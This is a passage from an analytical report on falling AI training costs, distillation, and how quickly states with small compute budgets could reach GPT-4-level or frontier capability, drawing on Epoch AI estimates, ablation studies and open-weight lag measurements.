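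Reasoning models also cost more to run, so total cost falls less than training compute does. Shah accepts that this would hardly matter if the tasks models do today were catastrophically risky, because each task costs so little.

Data quality is another source of disagreement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold each year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their architectures do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. The *Gradient Updates* essay, following an argument by Beren Millidge, suggests that most of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

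Whether such a case counts as an efficiency gain depends on whether the compute that went into the teacher is included, and the 3% leaves it out. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, though including them lowers the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. Outsiders often cannot tell which models were distilled.

The measured rate also depends on the reference point. A comparison with models from 2012 averages over a period when training runs were small and reasoning models did not exist, while Scher's data begin in 2023. Progress may have sped up. It may also be faster in large runs, as small-scale ablation experiments suggest.

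Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how scale-dependent algorithms can inflate the figures that circulate inside companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and reports a gain of slightly more than three times. If it had instead used the 2026 methods with the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed only 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumoured gains of ten times a year come from the first kind of calculation. The second kind is closer to what matters for a mid-tier state.

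After discussing these problems, the essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still estimates that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Different methods all find rapid progress, and individual cases support this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad exam, which implies a decline of 2 to 5 times a year.

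For dangerous capabilities, the lower half of the interval seems safer for planning if the state works alone, and a figure near ten seems safer if it can learn from stronger models. Neither estimate comes from tests of weapons-related skill. If developers have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, the compute needed for real skill in cyberattack or virology has fallen more slowly than the compute needed for a given benchmark score.

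### From compute to cost

Better chips also lower the cost of a capability, but more slowly. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, improves by about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, hardware alone would halve the cost of a capability every 32 months. This is slightly slower than Moore's law, which Epoch AI uses as its comparison for hardware and which implies a doubling every two years, or 1.4 times a year.

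Multiplying the two rates gives the fall in cost. If a is the yearly gain from algorithms, the cost halves every

12 × ln 2 / ln(1.3 × a)

months. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to a state whose budget is a tenth of what the capability costs today.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in cost | Cost halves every | A $1 billion capability after two years | State with $100 million waits |
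|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 times | 8.7 months | $148 million | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 3.9 times | 6.1 months | $66 million | 1.7 years |
| 6 | 7.8 times | 4.0 months | $16 million | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 13 times | 3.2 months | $6 million | 11 months |
| 20 | 26 times | 2.6 months | $1.5 million | 8 months |

Between the lowest and highest rows, the cost after two years differs by a factor of about 100, but the state's waiting time differs by a factor of only about 3.5. Using 1.4 instead of 1.3 for hardware would barely change the results; in the row for 3, the halving time would fall from 6.1 to 5.8 months. The costs cover only the final training run, not salaries or the many experiments that precede it.

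### The acceleration of 2026

Every estimate so far uses models released up to 2025. Since then, pre-training at OpenAI seems to have sped up sharply, according to the loss record that Pachocki published in November 2026. The record gives the loss as log-perplexity. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely next tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the level at which groundbreaking mathematics began, the equivalent is 2.1 tokens.

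Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, which meet in February 2026. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old pace but takes about one year at the new pace. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 and considers an avalanche of pre-training advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

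*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It explains that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Yet benchmark studies found efficiency rising severalfold each year over the same period.

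The compute needed can fall even while the loss curve stays flat. This happens when a company reaches the same loss while spending less on each run, which is what a poorer follower hopes for. A bigger training run also lowers loss without any gain in efficiency, so the 2026 slope alone is not enough to infer a new rate of algorithmic progress.

Some of the break may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this.

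In *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company released a backlog and then used compute it already had for several larger runs. The dates fit well. From GPT-4 in 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is about twice the pace of the slow years and less than a third of the recent pace. That average is probably a better guide to the underlying speed of progress than either line.

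General capability indices show no matching break. METR researchers suggested on December 5, 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This hypothesis is unconfirmed but plausible, because the indices test finished models that can reason at length before they answer, and writing out reasoning does not reduce the base model's loss. The record is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving quickly again, but much weaker evidence that the compute needed for a fixed capability is now falling seven times faster.

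### From one company to everyone else

OpenAI's gains also do not immediately reduce the compute that other developers need. Pachocki accepts that the published loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but a rival can learn from them only that an improvement is possible, because they do not include the training data, the code or a list of what failed.

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the capability scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's models apparently showed a similar speed-up about a year later, in late 2025. The post suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, even though it had plenty of money, talent and compute. The data are sparse, and many people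 instead attribute the later jump to AI agents helping with the research.

DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, this is unsurprising if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

A lag in methods is easy to add to the formula for the waiting time. If the state gets each algorithmic improvement d years after the leader, and hardware improvements at once, it waits

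T = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln(1.3 × a)

years, where R is how many times too small its budget is at today's best methods. With R = 10 and a = 3, a one-year lag lengthens the wait from 1.7 to 2.5 years. With a = 10, it doubles the wait, from 0.9 to 1.8 years. At that pace of progress, being a year late with the methods costs a state as much time as having a tenth of the money.

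## Experiments on the sources of efficiency gains

A state benefits from learning the leaders' methods quickly only if those methods also work in the training runs it can afford. Comparisons of released models cannot easily separate the effects of newer methods from those of extra compute, but experiments can. Researchers train a model with and without a method and measure how much compute each version needs to reach the same prediction error. The compute needed without the method divided by the compute needed with it is the method's compute-equivalent gain, so a method that cuts the compute to a third has a gain of 3.

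The efficiency gain from a new method may depend on the size of the run, so researchers write it as a function f of compute C. The new method needs C/f(C) operations to perform as well as the old one does with C. If f is constant, the method helps every developer equally, but if f rises with C, it helps developers with the largest runs most.

### Taking a modern model apart

An MIT team led by Hans Gundlach ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team replaced newer components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with older ones. The replaced components included the way the network encodes word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal values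 stable, and the optimiser that adjusts its weights.

Most of these components had a gain of less than 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with its successor, the Transformer, multiply to 21.7. But the gains overlapped, and when the team combined all the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9. Adding rough estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

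Two changes whose value grows with scale seem to account for most of the difference. One is the Transformer. The team trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and found that LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other is the balance between model size and data. Developers following a 2020 scaling law made their models too large for the amount of text they used. Under a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, developers increase both at the same rate, which makes more difference in larger runs.

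The team then extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, though far less than GPT-4 used. The shares in the table are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
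| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might yield a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring over the same period.

The extrapolation extends far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the essay behind the tenfold annual estimate, points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. From the first version of the paper, the essay derives a 20,000-fold or greater gain at 10^23 FLOP, much more than the revised figures imply. The finding that two big changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the size of the total gain, because it held when the MIT team varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. The team did no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning.

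The small scale in these experiments is also far below what would count as small for a state. A single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds. A state with a hundredth of the compute behind a 10^26 FLOP model would have 10^24 FLOP, or about 320 H100s for 90 days. That is nearly 80 times the scale used in the table, so the state would get the full benefit of the Transformer and of Chinchilla, which it can copy from published papers. It would be at a disadvantage only if more recent methods need still larger runs to improve efficiency. The experiments don't test whether they do, because they cover methods only up to 2023.

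### Better data may favour small models

Training data is a more promising source of gains for a small developer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy tasks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, while the newer model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

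The newer text collections are larger and much better filtered. Patel and Han suspect that the filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models can absorb nearly all text, and filtering too hard would leave them short of data. The collections are public, so a state can download them as easily as a company can.

Together, however, the two improvements gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, although multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. If a state's algorithms improved at that rate and its hardware at 1.3 times a year, a state with a budget 100 times too small would wait 6.5 years, compared with 3.4 years if its algorithms improved at the standard threefold rate. The 6.5-year estimate is probably too long, because 10^19 FLOP is only seven hours' work for one H100 and Patel and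 Han expect some methods to help only in larger runs. They also did not test synthetic data, which is text written by other models.

### Methods that need scale and methods that don't

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help large training runs but have little effect on small ones or even make them worse. The University of Chicago team first estimated gains from the papers that introduced the innovations. For example, one translation model built on the Transformer had matched the best older system with 3.3×10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7×10^19, a gain of about 23-fold. The team then tested five of the innovations on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

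| Innovation | Class | Gain estimated from papers | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
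| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (makes better use of chip memory) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention's efficiency gain is close to 1x because it doesn't change the number of operations, but it cut training time by about a fifth to a third.

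These results only partly support the distinction. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods may favour small developers. The two "dependent" methods stopped hurting performance as the model grew, but did not help at any size tested. Evidence for the large gains therefore comes from the older papers and from comparisons between models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips, but the two models differ in many ways besides whether they use mixture of experts.

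In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods. Their share is about 88% on a logarithmic scale, using the midpoints of the estimates in the table. Josephson concludes that export controls will slow a rival's progress without stopping it, mainly by making the big breakthroughs harder to find and confirm.

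Josephson discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. One such experiment could occupy every chip owned by the state with 320 H100s. Both of the team's models were far below that scale, so the results cannot show which newer methods would work in the state's own runs.

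### The compute it takes to invent a method

A state might also try to invent its own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and uses the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

The experiments behind many of the 36 advances used remarkably little compute. Those for the original Transformer paper used about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, an amount one H100 could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 advances needed a negligible number of operations, because they only make an existing calculation run faster. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, was tested on equipment equal to about 50 H100s.

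Barnett then estimated that capping compute at either the total used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett infers from this that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

That seems reasonable for China but less certain for a state with a few hundred chips. Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by value, although the most valuable one, the Transformer, would have been possible under either cap. A more serious problem is that published papers rarely include failed experiments or the later runs that prove a method works at scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A state with few chips could come up with promising ideas as easily as anyone else, but it would have trouble telling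 which ones were worth a three-month run.

The compute used to develop a new method is also rising, by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If this continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP on about 1,000 H100s. Developing a single method would then use up the whole training budget of the state in the example. Barnett, too, accepts that a shortage of compute might push researchers towards methods that need less of it.

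### Developers with a tenth of the compute

Some real developers are in a similar position, though they have far more compute than Iran or North Korea. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). The essay examines whether such developers can make up the difference by innovating faster, copying the leaders, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A strategy can close the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

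DeepSeek seems unlikely to be inventing efficient methods faster than leading companies. It has invented several, but leading companies spend most of their compute on experiments and can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of compute.

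Copying an existing system works better. Within seven months, a small academic team with only high-level information about Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 built an imitation called RoseTTAFold. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the compute. Anthropic reportedly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within two weeks of o1's announcement, though Epoch AI's only evidence for this is word of mouth.

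Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has saved them little trial and error. Leading companies also copy from their poorer rivals, especially when those rivals publish their models.

This last point matters for overtaking OpenAI but not for reaching a fixed, older level of ability, so the essay's doubts about copying apply only partly to the second goal. The essay's examples also all involve teams with strong researchers and access to good chips.

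### What distillation can save

Distillation is the most promising of these strategies. In its original sense, a student model learns the full set of probabilities that a teacher model assigns to possible answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that today's looser version is closer to training on synthetic data.

DeepSeek provided a useful test when it used about 800,000 examples to distill its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI reports the scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

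| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The model with 7 billion parameters kept 95% of the teacher's MATH score but only 69% of its GPQA score. The reduction in pre-training compute was several-fold for GPQA and more than a hundredfold for MATH. These results differ too much to infer a general reduction from any one test. For biological weapons, GPQA's science questions are probably the better guide, since knowledge is harder to fit into a small model than a mathematical procedure is.

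The examples came to about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training the largest student on them once takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could finish in about three weeks. That excludes pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid for.

Evidence across broader sets of tests is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the minis are worse at recalling facts.

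From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come very close to frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Narrow abilities may take even less compute. A student model tends to do best on the tasks its developer chose to imitate. Learning to reason in many different situations still seems to require reinforcement learning, which needs its own infrastructure and compute.

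### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies have alleged the largest known cases of distillation from closed models. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

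The accused companies had not responded by mid-July, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026). After American security agencies named six Chinese companies in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

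At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have collected over 100 billion tokens, far more than was needed to train the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek's alleged exchanges would have yielded only about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1, so that campaign alone can hardly explain DeepSeek's success. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubts that this is the main reason they keep up. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that losing access to the leading American models would not greatly hamper them. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls, says that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

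### A state with a hundredth of the compute

None of this evidence comes from a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute and no large technology industry behind it. As an illustration, suppose distillation saved such a state a factor of five. Its budget would then be 20 times too small instead of 100 times, and at the standard rate of progress its wait would fall from 3.4 to 2.2 years. (With the tenfold annual rate this would count some of the saving twice, because that rate already reflects distillation.)

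The saving could be smaller. If a developer scales model size and data in equal proportion, as Chinchilla recommends, a hundredth of the compute means a model with about a tenth of the parameters. By size alone, that would put the state's model between the two smallest students in the R1 test, where GPQA scores drop steeply. Those students also benefited from Alibaba's pre-training.

The state might not need fraudulent accounts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. But a state that can run such a teacher already has the teacher's capabilities, so distilling it would mainly produce a cheaper or more specialised model. To get a general ability that no open-weight model has, the state would need outputs from a closed model, whose owner can restrict access to selected customers.

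## How GPT-4-level capability spread, and the lag since

The spread of GPT-4-level capability between March 2023 and the end of 2025 is the closest thing to a direct test of what poorer developers can build. Developers with very different amounts of compute reached the same level one after another. Some also published their weights, so the record covers downloading a model as well as training one.

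### Who matched GPT-4, and with how much compute

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method from the Rosetta Stone paper. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126. The table shows each developer's first model to score at least 126, dated by the version that Epoch AI scored.

| Date | Model and developer | Country | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | ECI | Weights at release |
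|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | US | 2.1×10^25 | 1 | 126 | closed |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic | US | 1.6×10^25 | 0.8 | 127 | closed |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google | US | 1.6×10^25 | 0.8 | 127 | closed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, Meta | US | 3.8×10^25 | 1.8 | 129 | open |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2, Mistral | France | 2.1×10^25 | 1 | 128 | open, non-commercial |
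| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba | China | 7.8×10^24 | 0.4 | 129 | open |
| December 2024 | Grok-2, xAI | US | 3.0×10^25 | 1.4 | 131 | closed |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, Microsoft | US | 9.3×10^23 | 0.04 | 131 | open |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | China | 3.3×10^24 | 0.16 | 133 | open |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | China | 3.0×10^24 | 0.14 | 135 | open |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6, Zhipu AI | China | 4.4×10^24 | 0.2 | 141 | open |

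Some of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known. Kimi K2's score comes from an older edition of the index. Zhipu AI probably matched GPT-4 well before September 2025 with models that have no score.

Llama 3.1-405B was the first downloadable model to pass GPT-4 on this scale, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with a seventh of GPT-4's compute, had fallen a quarter of a point short in June 2024, a small gap given that the confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 122 to 134. Meta's smaller Llama 3-70B had already passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 122, in April 2024. Downloadable models therefore took roughly 13 to 16 months to reach GPT-4's level.

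The frontier was advancing slowly while other developers tried to catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. GPT-4o scored only three points above GPT-4 in May 2024. Since the first reasoning models appeared that September, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

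Meta reached GPT-4's level with brute force, while DeepSeek used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and got a better model. The usual rule of thumb shows where the saving over Meta came from. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In Llama 3.1-405B, all 405 billion parameters work on every token, while DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion:

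Llama 3.1-405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and comparing their training compute implies that the compute needed for GPT-4-level capability fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. This is close to the standard estimate of three. The true rate is probably higher than 2.8, since DeepSeek-V3 scores seven points higher than GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with Phi-4 implies a factor of about six a year, but this partly reflects distillation, because Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic data, including text from stronger models.

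The trend continued through 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scores 146, almost level with OpenAI's o3, and took a fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

### What DeepSeek-V3's published cost leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates that figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

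DeepSeek's reported hours are plausible, though Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million hours from general scaling formulas and the model's reported size and data. This suggests the reported figures are consistent with each other, but it cannot confirm that DeepSeek reported the size and data correctly.

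The dollar figure is much less useful to anyone who wants to build a similar model. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. Buying the cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost around $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting the network, building and power supply. Post-training cost almost nothing, but it relied on distillation from an R1 model, whose own training is not in the total.

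DeepSeek's run also went unusually well. The company reports that it had no unrecoverable jumps in the training error and never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. A team attempting its first large run will probably waste some compute.

Judging by total chip-hours, an experienced team that already knew what to do needed about 1,300 H800s for 90 days, which is a fairly small amount of hardware. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. For a state under sanctions, the number of chips is likewise more informative than the $5.6 million figure.

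### Few countries trained such a model, but all could download one

The table contains 11 developers: six American, four Chinese and one French. This is a minimum, because many smaller developers' models have no score.

Counting by training compute gives a slightly different list. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. Another 22 might have exceeded that threshold. The 33 came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), one French and one Saudi (the oil company Aramco). DeepSeek is missing because it needed less compute, and Aramco's inclusion does not show that its model matched GPT-4.

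Together the lists include 16 developers in four countries, none of them Russia, Iran or North Korea. Almost three years after GPT-4, and despite a large fall in the compute needed, most documented cases of training a model on this scale were still in the two leading states. The few exceptions were in rich countries that could buy chips.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework written for governments, lists Apertus-70B, a model that Swiss public institutions trained from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. The training used 4,096 chips and some 6 million chip-hours. By the rule of thumb, that is 6.3×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what DeepSeek used. This much compute is thus within reach of a small, rich state with legal access to chips, although it does not show that Apertus reached GPT-4's level.

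Building on another developer's model takes far less compute. Singapore's SEA-LION project further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on 200 billion tokens to improve its Southeast Asian languages. According to the same comparison, this took about 76,000 chip-hours, an eightieth of what Apertus needed. A smaller version built on Google's Gemma took about a week to train on eight H100s. Russian developers have also built on foreign models.

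After Meta published Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, any country with an internet connection could download a model at GPT-4's level, whatever uses the model's licence permitted. This access hardly depended on how many countries could train such a model themselves.

### GPT-4's level on a single chip

Users with little hardware have trouble running a very large downloaded model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100s. Smaller models removed that obstacle within months.

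Phi-4's 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model at GPT-4's level by ECI score could therefore run on one consumer chip 21 months after GPT-4's release, and on cheaper cards if users compressed the weights. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, has the same score and also fits on a gaming card when compressed.

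In August 2025, OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141. Stored at about half a byte per parameter, it fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. The first closed model to reach that score was o1, about eight months earlier. Also in August, Epoch AI estimated that an RTX 5090, a graphics card priced under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

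These comparisons probably overstate the small models' abilities. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. A single chip can also serve only one or a few users at a time, so this evidence is about access to a capability, not large-scale use.

### How analysts measure the lag

Analysts usually measure the capability lag of an open-weight model backward, from the date its weights became public to the first date a closed model scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale intended for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

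The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. On the same index, earlier lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

A state that wants to know when it could download a model as capable as today's best closed one needs a forecast. In July, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) made one in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, extending the trend of Chinese models to predict that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. That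 took seven months, although ECI, the index used for the forecast, might give a different result.

Because companies release models in jumps, the measured lag also depends on which closed model is chosen for comparison. Using the closed model that scores just above the follower gives a shorter lag than using the one just below. For Kimi K3, scaling01 gets 4.4 months with the first method and 5.3 with the second. Fitting trend lines to the closed models and the followers gives 6.1 months, but a trend line can miss a real break in the trend.

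Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how far open-weight models trail the frontier on average. In October 2025, it put the lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and 8 points for models released since January. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to advance 8 points, so four months is a poor guide to how long users must wait for open-weight models to match the current frontier.

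Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. This lag is longer than the open-weight lag mainly because the best open-weight models used to be American. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that counting only Chinese open models makes the gap notably larger before July 2024 but almost no different from then on.

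### One model, several lags

The lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, but just over 5 months behind on ECI. Raschka's figure from the Progress Index is about 3 months, though the starting dates differ slightly because Raschka counts from the publication of the weights. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strongest in these areas.

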